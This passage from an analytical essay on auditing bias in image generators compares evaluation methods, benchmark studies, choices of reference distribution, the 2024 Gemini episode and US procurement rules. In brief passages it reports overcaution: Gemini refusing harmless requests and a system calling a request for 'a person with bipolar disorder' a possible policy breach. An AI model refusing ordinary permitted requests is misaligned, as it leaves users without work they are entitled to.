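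| Evaluation | Stage | Cases | Evaluator | Example for an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Before | Artificial | Insiders | The provider runs a fixed list of job prompts |
| Bug bounty | Before | Artificial | Outsiders | The provider pays people to find prompts that produce degrading pictures |
| Historical data | Before | Real | Insiders | The provider tries last year's customer requests on the new model |
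| Compliance audit | Before | Real | Outsiders | An auditor runs a publisher's real picture briefs before the publisher adopts the tool |
| Simulation | After | Artificial | Insiders | Software plays a customer who asks for several rounds of changes |
| Public red teaming | After | Artificial | Outsiders | Volunteers try to provoke racist pictures |
| A/B testing | After | Real | Insiders | Half the customers get a new prompt rewriter, and the company compares complaints |
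| Incident reporting | After | Real | Outsiders | A clinic reports that its woman doctor came out as a nurse |

The three questions are more useful than the eight names. Gupta and Brown, for example, were outsiders who tested released versions of Stable Diffusion with artificial prompts, so their audit falls in the same row as public red teaming, although they weren't trying to provoke bad outputs. Most published audits of image generators belong in that row too, so most of the evidence comes from one of the eight combinations.

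Even two evaluations in the same row can find different things. Raman and colleagues note that incident reports tend to miss harms such as erasure, in which a group doesn't appear. A lecturer who asks for a picture of someone programming and gets a man has nothing to report. The study by Entezami and colleagues belongs in the same row, since they were outsiders who used real course material on a released model, but they made enough requests to see that getting a man was not due to chance.

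Artificial cases have a different weakness, because swapping one group for another in a prompt can change more than the group. If a generator fails more often on "a man in a sari" than on "a woman in a sari", the reason might be that the first request is unusual, not that the generator treats men worse in general. Raman and colleagues therefore want real cases to be the main evidence, with artificial ones used to isolate particular faults. The Fairness Card instead makes paired prompts compulsory and real requests optional.

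### Why not set a quota?

Raman and colleagues reject fixed quotas for general-purpose systems, such as a requirement that no group appear less than 80% as often as another, because a rule written before anyone knows the use will sometimes require the wrong thing. Regulators can still require disclosure and testing without knowing the use.

This is a strong argument against a single quota for everything, and the earlier comparison of a careers brochure with a labour report supports it. The argument is much weaker when the use is known. Raman and colleagues accept that laws for particular fields can set numerical thresholds as guidance, and the buyer of a recruitment tool could write such a threshold into its contract.

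The argument is also weak against a minimum standard for prompt adherence, because a regulator could set one without first deciding how many engineers in generated images should be women.

A company can meet every requirement about process and still sell a badly skewed product. Raman and colleagues hope that public results will embarrass companies into improving, and cite audits that led to changes in facial analysis and policing software. They acknowledge that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, and that market pressure alone won't produce enough disclosure.

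Data on real uses would probably help image auditors more than anything else on the list, because it could limit cherry-picking of prompts. Suppose a generator draws 20% women when asked for one person and 50% when asked for a group. If 70% of a service's requests are for groups, its customers see 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41% women. If only 20% are for groups, they see 26%. A company that kept its usage secret could choose whichever mix looked better.

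Companies mostly keep usage data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions and found that usage data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although the researchers had also changed many of the questions and the set of companies. Midjourney, the only one of the 13 known mainly for its image generator, scored 14.

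## Does a general bias score predict bias in a particular use?

Companies rarely publish what people do with their image generators, so most buyers have only a general bias score to go on. That score could misstate the amount of bias in their particular use, which matters to buyers who have set a limit on bias. It could also rank the generators in the wrong order, which matters to anyone choosing between them. Scores can misstate the amount of bias in every generator and still rank them correctly.

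The most direct tests so far used language models.

### Picking the least biased language model

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether the model that scores as least biased on short, abstract tests also scores as least biased on longer, more realistic writing tasks.

In one abstract task, the model must say who "he" is in a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and then do the same with "she" in place of "he". A biased model is more confident of the right answer when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The other task compares the probabilities the model gives to male and female words after an unfinished phrase, such as "accountant is". Lum and colleagues scored this second task twice, once with the absolute gap between those probabilities and once with the signed gap, which made three abstract tests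 in all.

For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do some job, profiles of imaginary customers like those product designers use, and short exercises for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 versions for each of 40 occupations. The researchers counted the pronouns and calculated the same three scores.

Lum and colleagues tested seven models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llamas, the middle size was the least biased on all three abstract tests. On three writing tasks with three scores each, it was the least biased on only two of the nine scores, while a Llama picked at random would average three. They report a similar pattern for Google's models. Results also differed between writing tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories didn't predict a good result on customer profiles.

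The study is small for such a broad conclusion. If the abstract tests picked the right model half the time, they would be quite useful, but they would still get two or fewer of the nine comparisons right about 9% of the time. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, and they aren't, because they share the same models and occupations. The models are also long out of date, and the researchers made up the prompts instead of collecting them from users.

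Bouchard later ran a bigger comparison, with two OpenAI models, three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and five sets of prompts. Each model gave about 25,000 responses to each set, and a classifier judged whether each response contained a stereotype. These are the percentages that did:

| Model | Provocative openings to continue | Harmless openings to continue | Conversations to summarise | Opinions on gender stereotypes | Unfinished sentences about people |
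|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 23.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 28.4 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 24.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 3.1 |

GPT-4o is the best of the five in the first column and the worst in the last. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

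correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Between the first and last columns, GPT-4o moves four places and each of the others moves one. The squared changes add up to 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20. With five models, the correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

This result depends entirely on GPT-4o. The other four models are in the same order in both columns, but with only five models, one exception is enough to eliminate the correlation. Across all ten pairs of columns, the average correlation is about 0.17, which is weak but positive.

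A buyer probably cares more about how much worse a bad choice would be than about correlations. A buyer who picked GPT-4o because of the first column would get a model that was 0.1 points worse than the best one on harmless openings, 1.1 on opinions, 3.3 on summaries and 5.2 on unfinished sentences. That averages 2.4 points worse than the best, compared with 3.6 for a model picked at random. So the first column was a slightly useful guide overall, but picking at random would have been better on two of the four other sets.

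The answer also depends on the metric. Bouchard measured how unevenly stereotyped words appear alongside words for different groups. On this metric, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on four of the five sets, and on the fifth it trailed the leader by only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. This metric alone would suggest that general scores predict bias in particular uses fairly well.

All five sets come from academic datasets, which stand in for real uses. The last has only 78 pairs of prompts, such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". The models responded to each prompt hundreds of times, so a few odd prompts could account for GPT-4o's poor result.

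### Predicting whether a model will pass

A model's amount of bias is harder to predict than its rank among other models. In Bouchard's table, a typical model's stereotype rate varies by 17 points between its best and worst prompt sets, while the best and worst models on a typical set differ by only 7. But the questions about gender stereotypes separated the models by almost 18 points, twice as much as GPT-4o's rate varied across all five sets.

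Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced toxic text in 64.5% of its responses to the set of provocative openings and 0.5% of its responses to the harmless set. A company whose users write both kinds of opening would need to know the proportion of each to estimate how often the model would produce toxic text for them.

When a pass mark is involved, such differences can reverse the verdict. Vladimirova and colleagues, who proposed the Fairness Card, demonstrated this with a single language model, Qwen2.5-7B. They asked it to write about a man or a woman, either Christian or Muslim, who worked as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher. The requests were for four kinds of text. With five wordings of each request, two settings for randomness and five seeds, they collected 3,200 texts. They then counted the texts that contained a word from a list of stereotyped terms:

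| Kind of text | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of a job applicant | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| Report of a workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Personnel memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| All four together | 8.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

Suppose an auditor fails a model for any group whose rate exceeds 5%. This model fails for every group on stories but passes for every group on personnel memos. It also fails for every group on the combined score, so a personnel department that relied on that score would reject a model that passes on the only kind of text the department needs. The worst-affected group is Christian men in the applicant profiles and Muslim men in everything else.

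The memos pass only narrowly. Each cell in the table covers 200 texts, so the 4.0% for Muslim men has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, and the true rate could be above the threshold. In a companion test, the worst group's rate varied between 9.4% and 12.5% when only the seeds changed. But the gap between stories and memos is far too large to be due to chance.

A bigger worry is the list of words, which includes "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional". A story is probably more likely than a personnel memo to mention a quiet office. The stories were also about 30% longer. Some of the difference may come from the ordinary vocabulary of fiction, in which case the counting method failed when the kind of text changed. Supporters of use-specific audits could fairly reply that this is a reason to adapt the method to the use.

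### Sending the carpenter to the supermarket

Image generators might be more consistent than this. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they depict an occupation the same way in different settings. The study used 1,656 prompts about 92 occupations. Some prompts named no setting ("a photo of a doctor"), some named a fitting one such as a clinic, and some named an unrelated one such as a park or a supermarket. FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and two versions of Stable Diffusion each drew ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 66,240. GPT-5 mini described every picture under 30 headings, including gender, clothing, objects and camera angle.

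The first of their two measures, bias intensity, is a measure of how concentrated the labels are under one heading:

intensity = 1 − H / log k

Here *k* is the number of possible labels and *H* is the entropy, a standard measure of variety. If the labels have shares p₁ to pₖ, the entropy is −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ). An even split between two genders gives an intensity of 0, a 90/10 split gives 0.53, and a single gender gives 1. The intensity doesn't depend on which label is most common, so a generator that drew only men in offices and only women in parks would score 1 in both places.

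The second measure, the context consistency score, therefore follows one label across the three kinds of setting:

consistency = P / (1 + R)

The score is *P* / (1 + *R*), where *P* is the percentage of all the pictures with a given label and *R* is the difference in percentage points between the settings where that label is most and least common. Stable Diffusion XL drew every dancer as a woman in every setting, so it scored 100 / (1 + 0) = 100. FLUX.1 drew women in about 98% of its pictures of dancers, with a range of 4 points, and scored only about 20. A small difference between settings lowers the score so much that the plain percentages are easier to interpret.

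In all four models, 98% or more of the dancers, nurses and flight attendants were women, and 97% or more of the carpenters and politicians were men. These shares changed little between settings. Clothing and tools often persisted too, but at lower rates. Bakers had aprons in roughly a third of the pictures in every setting, and welders had gloves almost as often. The background and framing changed the most.

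This supports the use of common tests. If a generator produces only men for "a photo of a carpenter", a buyer can safely expect it to produce men when the prompt describes a carpenter shopping.

But Kolli and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate persistence, and a share of 99% has little room to change. Milder skews were less stable. Scientists in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures were 83% men overall, but the share varied with the setting by a statistically significant amount. The same was true of the model's stage managers (85% men) and of FLUX.1's housekeepers (86% women). Kolli and colleagues also report that 93% of the associations they checked held up when the wording changed, but the average label in that analysis appeared in only about 1% of the pictures, and changes in something that rare are very hard to detect.

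Other changes to a prompt can matter more than the location it names. A benchmark with a hundred locations could still miss the gap Entezami and colleagues found between people programming alone and people programming together.

*ContextBias* reports as its main result that unrelated settings raised the average intensity from 0.452 to 0.499. But when Kolli and colleagues calculated the intensity for each occupation separately and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. The main result therefore does not establish that generators stereotype people more when they show them away from work.

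An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of nurses and mechanics. When it shows them at work, all the nurses are women and all the mechanics are men. Each occupation has an intensity of 1, but the combined intensity is 0 because half the people are women. When it shows them in a supermarket, 80% of the people in each occupation are men. The intensity for each occupation falls to 0.28 because neither is all one gender, and the combined intensity rises to 0.28 because both are now mostly men.

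Which figure matters depends on the customer. A publisher of careers guides shows readers one occupation at a time, so it should look at the separate figures. A picture library might care more about the whole collection. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure measures harm, since a baker in an apron raises the intensity just as a male politician does.

The findings on gender are also more reliable than those on skin tone. When the prompt stated a gender, GPT-5 mini's label matched it in more than 99% of the pictures. Its skin tone label matched the prompt in only 50% of FLUX.1's pictures, either because GPT-5 mini mislabeled them or because FLUX.1 did not follow the prompt.

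### Does the ranking of image generators hold?

*ContextBias* follows associations within each model, so it doesn't reveal whether a buyer would choose the same generator for different jobs. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, come closer to that question. They compared three small open models with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a score that averages three things: the gap between groups, the lack of variety, and the share of stereotyped terms in automatic captions of the pictures. Zero is best and 1 is worst. Three of their five prompts were about people:

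| Generator | The most beautiful person in the world | A doctor performing surgery | A festival in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| BK-SDM Base | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Koala Lightning | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A different model scores best on each prompt. Gemini scores best on the beauty prompt and worst on the surgery prompt, for which it drew only women. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the best average over all five prompts, two of which were about an animal and an insect, but Gemini would have the best average if the surgery prompt were left out.

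The surgeons' score of 0.06 is misleading because in 42% of the pictures, masks and gowns hid so much of the doctor that the labelling program couldn't assign a gender. Another 24% showed men and 34% showed women, so men could make up anywhere from 24% to 66% of the surgeons. Jaiswal and colleagues accept that the masks artificially lower the score, though they also describe the effect as a way of reducing bias.

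Both descriptions have some merit. Someone who walks past a hospital poster can't see a masked surgeon's gender either, so the pictures do display less of a skew, though many people may assume the surgeon is a man. But for an auditor who wants to know what the generator draws by default, the masked pictures are missing data. A score based on pictures of surgeons would be a poor guide to bias in the same model's pictures of family doctors, who don't usually wear masks.

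The changes in ranking are also weaker evidence than they look, because each column comes from one prompt and Gemini drew only 15 pictures per prompt. The columns measure different traits, too. The beauty prompt mainly tests ethnicity, and the surgery prompt tests gender. A common test can handle that difference with separate columns, as HEIM does. A study would have to hold the trait constant to show that the use matters.

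### Same model, different settings

A deployer can also change how a generator behaves without touching the prompt. Most image generators of the Stable Diffusion type have a setting called the guidance scale, which controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step of turning random noise into a picture, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two:

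estimate = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

When the guidance scale, *w*, is 1, the model uses the estimate made with the prompt unchanged. Higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect, which tends to reduce variety and can change the mix of people in the images.

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 at guidance scales of up to 20, with and without StayFair, an add-on designed to keep the model fair at every scale. CLIP rated each picture from 0 (feminine) to 1 (masculine). The researchers measured how far the average rating was from 0.5 at each scale, took the largest distance, and set a limit of 0.10. The model fails if the whole range of plausible values for that distance is above the limit and passes if the whole range is below it. Otherwise, the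 result is inconclusive.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With StayFair | Verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | 0.162 to 0.263 | Fails |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | 0.338 to 0.439 | Fails |
| Lead scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | 0.041 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |

The standard model's lawyers leaned masculine and its librarians leaned feminine across the scales, so in these two cases the choice of prompt mattered more than the setting. StayFair's benefit also varied by prompt. It cut the gap by about 0.2 for lawyers but only about 0.07 for librarians, so a test on lawyers alone would overstate its benefit for librarians. The estimated gap was still smaller with StayFair on all three prompts, so a general test would have ranked the two versions correctly but misjudged the size of the improvement.

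Rahman and colleagues based these verdicts on the predictions of a small model trained to predict CLIP's ratings, instead of on finished pictures. This was 19 times faster, but in their checks on the standard model, the distance between the predicted and real ratings of scientists reached 0.093, nearly the entire tolerance of 0.10. The ranges in the table don't allow for this error. CLIP's ratings are also a questionable measure of gender.

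Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a fix that worked at one guidance scale did not hold at others. Language models have comparable settings. Vladimirova and colleagues told a Mistral model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which from an irrelevant clue about birdwatching and travel. With one version of the clue and a low randomness setting, it picked Elena 50% of the time and Philippe 26%. With a higher setting, the figures were 26% and 28%. The remaining answers were unclear. Each pair of figures comes from only 50 answers, but they suggest that a provider's published score may not apply once a customer changes the defaults.

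### The experiment that would settle it

None of these image studies compares generators across real uses. They change a model setting or the wording of a prompt, for example by placing a carpenter in a supermarket. A deployment also has its own customers, prompt rewriter and filters, and often an employee who decides which pictures to keep. The evidence from language models is more direct, but the researchers still invented the tasks or took them from academic datasets.

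A decisive study would put each of about twenty generators into several working products, such as a careers publisher's picture tool, a health agency's poster maker and an architect's drawing program. The researchers would collect a few hundred real requests from each product's users and run them through every generator, with the product's rewriter and filters switched on. They would keep blocked requests in the data. People who didn't know which generator had made each picture would label the pictures, and each deployer would define failure beforehand. The researchers would also run a common benchmark, such as INFELM, on the same generators.

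Five generators are too few to test whether a general bias score predicts bias in a particular use, because two unrelated rankings of five generators have a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in six. With twenty generators, that happens less than one time in 200.

The researchers would also need to run everything twice with different seeds. If the ranking for health posters changes greatly between runs, its mismatch with the benchmark means very little.

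The most useful result would show how much worse the benchmark's top-ranked generator performs in each product than the best generator for that product. If the gap were never more than a point or two, buyers could choose a generator from a public table and spend their money on checking that it meets their own pass mark. If the gap were small for posters but large for architects' drawings, only the architects would need their own comparison.

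The study should publish raw counts along with the scores, so that each deployer can apply its own reference distribution.

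## What should the generated images be compared with?

A deployer with raw counts still has to pick a reference distribution, and in the earlier example of two generators the pick reversed the ranking. There are five main candidates:

| Reference | Best reason for it | A use where it fits | A use where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | No group becomes the default picture of a role | A careers brochure for teenagers | A news story about how few women run large companies |
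| Workforce or population statistics | Viewers who treat the pictures as information learn something true | A report on who works in engineering now | A campaign to recruit men into nursing |
| The historical record | Changing who was there falsifies the event | A textbook picture of the American Founding Fathers | A display about workers whom the records left out |
| The audience's own population | People can see themselves in the service | A city clinic's leaflets for its patients | A Brazilian textbook's chapter on Japan |
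| A target the deployer declares | The deployer knows the purpose and answers for the result | A nursing school that wants men in 40% of its advertisements | A company that declares whatever mix its generator already draws |

Equal shares of men and women have some experimental support. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), people saw six generated pictures, either all of men or three of men and three of women, and then answered a question. On all four questions tested, people who saw the balanced sets gave less biased answers than people who saw no pictures. But the study tested no mix in between, so a school can't learn from it whether showing 50% women reduces bias more than showing 30%.

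Equal shares are also less neutral than they sound, because they depend on which groups the auditor lists. FairFace, a program that labels faces, has seven racial categories, and three of them are East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. Equal shares of the seven would make 43% of the people Asian and 14% white. If the auditor lists only white, Asian and Black people, both figures become 33%.

An auditor who compares the images with official statistics has to choose a country, a year, and whether to count the people in a job or the whole population, so the comparison is less objective than it looks.

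Researchers sometimes also compare the generated images with the generator's own training images. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although the training set had 25%. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues collected more than 1.8 million training pictures of over 150 occupations to look for this kind of exaggeration in Stable Diffusion (*Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, 2024). The comparison helps a developer find where a skew comes from, but the training set is a poor target because hardly anyone wants a brochure to match the mix of people in pictures scraped from the internet.

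### The Gemini episode

In February 2024 Google let its Gemini app generate pictures of people, then paused the feature three weeks later. Users had asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era and had got racially diverse groups, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Gemini also added non-white people to pictures of the Founding Fathers.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explains that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Raghavan admits that the tuning "failed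 to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

Google's aim was reasonable for dog walkers. The mistake was to apply it where history had already settled who was in the picture.

A bias audit could easily have missed this. If its prompts were all about modern jobs, the tuning would have looked like an improvement. Raghavan also describes the tuning as part of the Gemini app, which Google built on a model called Imagen 2, so an audit of Imagen 2 alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

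### How much accuracy does a diversity instruction cost?

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the problem on 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a kind of participant, and lists the groups that took part. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of the participants, with and without an added instruction. One instruction asked for people "from diverse gender / racial groups", and the other added that anyone can fill the role, whatever their gender or skin colour. They then used FairFace to label the faces.

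Their most relevant measures here are accuracy and excess diversity. Accuracy is the share of all possible groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. Excess diversity is the number of groups in the picture minus the number at the actual event, divided by the number of possible groups. Suppose only white people attended a meeting, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture correctly includes or leaves out five of the seven possible groups, so its accuracy is 71%, and its excess diversity is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

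These are the results for DALL-E 3:

| Instruction | Accuracy, race | Excess diversity, race | Accuracy, gender | Excess diversity, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| "From diverse groups" | 56.6% | 28.4% | 71.7% | 21.3% |
| "Anyone can fill the role" | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| "From diverse groups", plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 8.5% |
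| "Anyone can fill the role", plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

The instructions lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Wan and colleagues lead with a more dramatic figure, a 181.66% increase in excess diversity, which is the average of four relative increases for DALL-E 3: about 50% and 63% for race, and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large mainly because the starting figure was only 5.2%. In percentage points, excess diversity rose by 9 to 12 for race and about 16 for gender.

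Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost less accuracy, but one of its gender results matches DALL-E 3's to two decimal places on all four of the paper's measures, probably because of a copying error. The error is more likely to be in Stable Diffusion's figures, because DALL-E 3's figures for the two instructions are close to each other.

Without any instruction, DALL-E 3 was right about only 65% of the racial groups, so turning off a diversity rule doesn't give a school historically accurate pictures. In the race cases where an instruction made DALL-E 3's pictures more diverse, accuracy fell 64% of the time, so more diversity didn't always mean less accuracy.

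The last two rows of the table suggest that much of the conflict is avoidable. A language model looked up who took part in the event and added the facts to the prompt. With that help, DALL-E 3 was more accurate on race under a diversity instruction than it had been without one. The test favours this method, though, because the researchers used the same kind of Wikipedia search to write the answer key. GPT-4o labelled the key, and two people who checked 130 entries found about 93% of the labels correct.

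### Ordinary people in the past

Both of those generators are now old. OpenAI's 2025 test with prompts such as "the founding fathers" suggests that at least one company has learned to handle famous cases. Prompts about ordinary people in the past are harder to judge.

In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three open models to generate 30,000 images of people doing 100 everyday activities in ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, with ten images for each combination of model, activity and period. They did not ask for diversity in any prompt. FLUX.1 Schnell overrepresented men in most scenes, including cooking, and women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries. White people appeared too often in general, but scenes of farming and religion had surprisingly many non-white people.

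Nobody has worldwide records of who did what, so "too many" here means more than GPT-4o estimated. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked its estimates against published figures for education, farming and work, and found an average error of 4.64 points. The published figures go back only to the 19th century, so the estimates for the 17th and 18th centuries are the least certain.

A deeper problem is that the prompts are too vague to be a good test of accuracy. "A person farming in the 18th century" names no country, and most people in the 18th century lived in Asia, so a picture that looks right for France would be a bad sample of the world's farmers. The historical record is a good reference only for prompts specific enough to be compared with it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić offer their estimates as one way of judging the pictures, not as a standard to meet.

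### Groups that don't cross borders

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also couldn't check their racial estimates directly, because the published statistics they used, from the website Our World in Data, don't include race. They had GPT-4o estimate shares by continent and checked those instead. But their main results still compare races, using FairFace's categories, so we can learn little from the check about whether the racial estimates are right.

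This problem will keep arising in international audits because countries differ in whether and how they classify people by race. The French census doesn't ask about race. In Britain "Asian" usually means someone whose family comes from India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while Americans more often use it for people with Chinese, Korean or Japanese roots. Auditors in London and Los Angeles could both set a target of 33% Asian people but expect quite different images.

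Skin-tone scales avoid racial labels, but an auditor who uses one still has to decide what to compare the images with. Censuses don't record skin tone on the Monk scale, for example, so an auditor who uses it has no official figures for comparison. The auditor will probably fall back on an even spread across the scale, which can then become the standard without anyone arguing for it.

### The American order on "woke AI"

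On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is an unnamed model, presumably Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Trump blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which in the order includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

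Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow the principles of "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality". Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies to models that produce text, so it doesn't directly cover image generators, even though its first example is about pictures.

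In December 2025, the head of the White House budget office issued guidance for federal agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask sellers of language models for documents, such as a usage policy and a model card, and for a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the methods and results of the seller's bias tests. Under the guidance, agencies buying image tools should take the same approach to documentation "where practicable".

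The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, then spent most of 2026 turning this into a contract clause. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped that example but kept the requirement for historical accuracy.

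EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners objected that nobody had defined neutrality, so the government could judge models largely as it liked. The final version is milder: Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone and that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government can still run its own tests for bias, and contractors have seven days to report a change that makes bias materially worse.

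The GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers products in which a language model is a material feature, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It might therefore cover a chatbot that also generates images, but probably not a stand-alone image generator.

None of these documents specifies a reference distribution. They do provide grounds for objecting to images that change the race or sex of real historical people, but almost nobody defends such changes. For a prompt like "an engineer", it is unclear from these documents what the images should be compared with.

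The word "manipulation" is a problem because it only makes sense relative to a starting point. Suppose a generator's pictures of engineers include no women, in a country where 16% of engineers are women, and a prompt rewriter raises the share to 16%. The rewriter has manipulated the pictures relative to the untouched model's output, but corrected them relative to the facts. Anyone who calls the change manipulation is treating the mix in the training images as the standard, probably without meaning to.

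The exception for judgements that users can see may matter more in practice. A design tool that shows customers its target mix and lets them change it would have a good argument that it complies with the order, whatever the target.

### What users and depicted people want

Asking people what the images should be compared with could help, but researchers have mostly asked them about other things. Smith and colleagues list interviews and focus groups in which people recognised missing groups and stereotypes in generated pictures, and described them as demeaning or harmful to society. In one study they cite, a participant asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" and the system replied that the request might break its content policy. An auditor can use complaints like these to decide which harms to look for, but not to decide whether 30% or 50% of the engineers in the images should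 be women.

The answer may vary with the images' purpose. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić cite research by Shaw and colleagues, who found that users accept diversity more readily when it suits the context and the system is open about it. That would explain why the same people could be happy with a varied set of dog walkers but angry about the soldiers.

*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a design tool whose makers asked users more directly. They interviewed eight people about their need for variety in reference pictures, then had them think aloud as they wrote prompts and looked through ten pictures at a time. A study like this can show what designers look for, but eight people, most of them young, can't speak for the public or for the groups in the pictures.

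A better study would ask the same people to choose the mix of groups shown in images for several uses, such as a careers brochure, a labour report and a clinic's leaflet. Participants should come from more than one country and include members of the groups shown. If their choices hardly changed from one use to another, the case for a separate reference for each use would be weaker than it looks.

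### Tools that leave the choice open

Some toolmakers leave the choice of reference to the tester. With ImageBiTe, a free program its developers describe on the website Modeling Languages, the tester lists the groups, gives an expected share and a tolerance for each, and sets a limit above which a group counts as a stereotype. The program writes the prompts from a library of 25 templates, sends them to the generators, and has a multimodal language model label the pictures.

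In an example from ImageBiTe's developers, the tester expects 33% each of white, Asian and Black people, give or take 5%, and sets a stereotype limit of 80%. A generator draws six janitors, five of them Black and one Asian. ImageBiTe reports that Black people are a stereotype for janitors, that Asian people are under-represented, and that white people are missing.

Five out of six is a striking result, but the test is far too strict for six pictures, because only a set with two people from each group would pass. A generator that chose among the three groups with equal probability would fail about 88% of the time. The developers' sample settings for gender are better, with ten pictures per prompt and a target of 50% give or take 10 points, but a generator that chose between two genders with equal probability would still fail about a third of the time.

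Testers can fix that by asking for more pictures, but bad targets are harder to fix. ImageBiTe's settings file has a space for the reason behind each requirement, which is a good idea, but the program can't check whether the reason is good, so a company whose generator draws 80% men could set 80% as its target and pass.

Fair Diffusion (Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) is a tool that changes the images Stable Diffusion generates instead of testing them. The user fills in a table that links a word such as "firefighter" to a desired mix. When the word appears in a prompt, the program adds a fairness term to the calculation that the guidance scale controls.

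The fairness term pushes the picture towards one description and away from another. If the user wants 30% women, the program pushes towards "female" and away from "male" in a random 30% of pictures, and does the reverse in the rest. A classifier then checks whether the finished pictures have the requested mix, because the push doesn't always work.

Friedrich and colleagues point out that developers who filter the training data would need a separate dataset and model for every definition of fairness. With Fair Diffusion, a school and a statistics office could use the same model with different tables. But a table keyed to single words can repeat Google's mistake, because an entry for "senator" would also change the senators of ancient Rome unless someone added an exception.

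### Does the use settle the target?

Sometimes anyone who understands what an image is for can see what it should be compared with. A textbook picture of the Founding Fathers has to show the men who were there, and the pictures in a labour report shouldn't contradict its tables.

Two teachers could agree about the careers brochure's readers, purpose and prompts and still disagree about how many of its pictures should show women. One wants women in half of the pictures, so that girls see engineering as open to them. The other wants a share closer to the real 16%, because a girl who chooses engineering will probably be one of the few women on her course, and the school should be honest about that.

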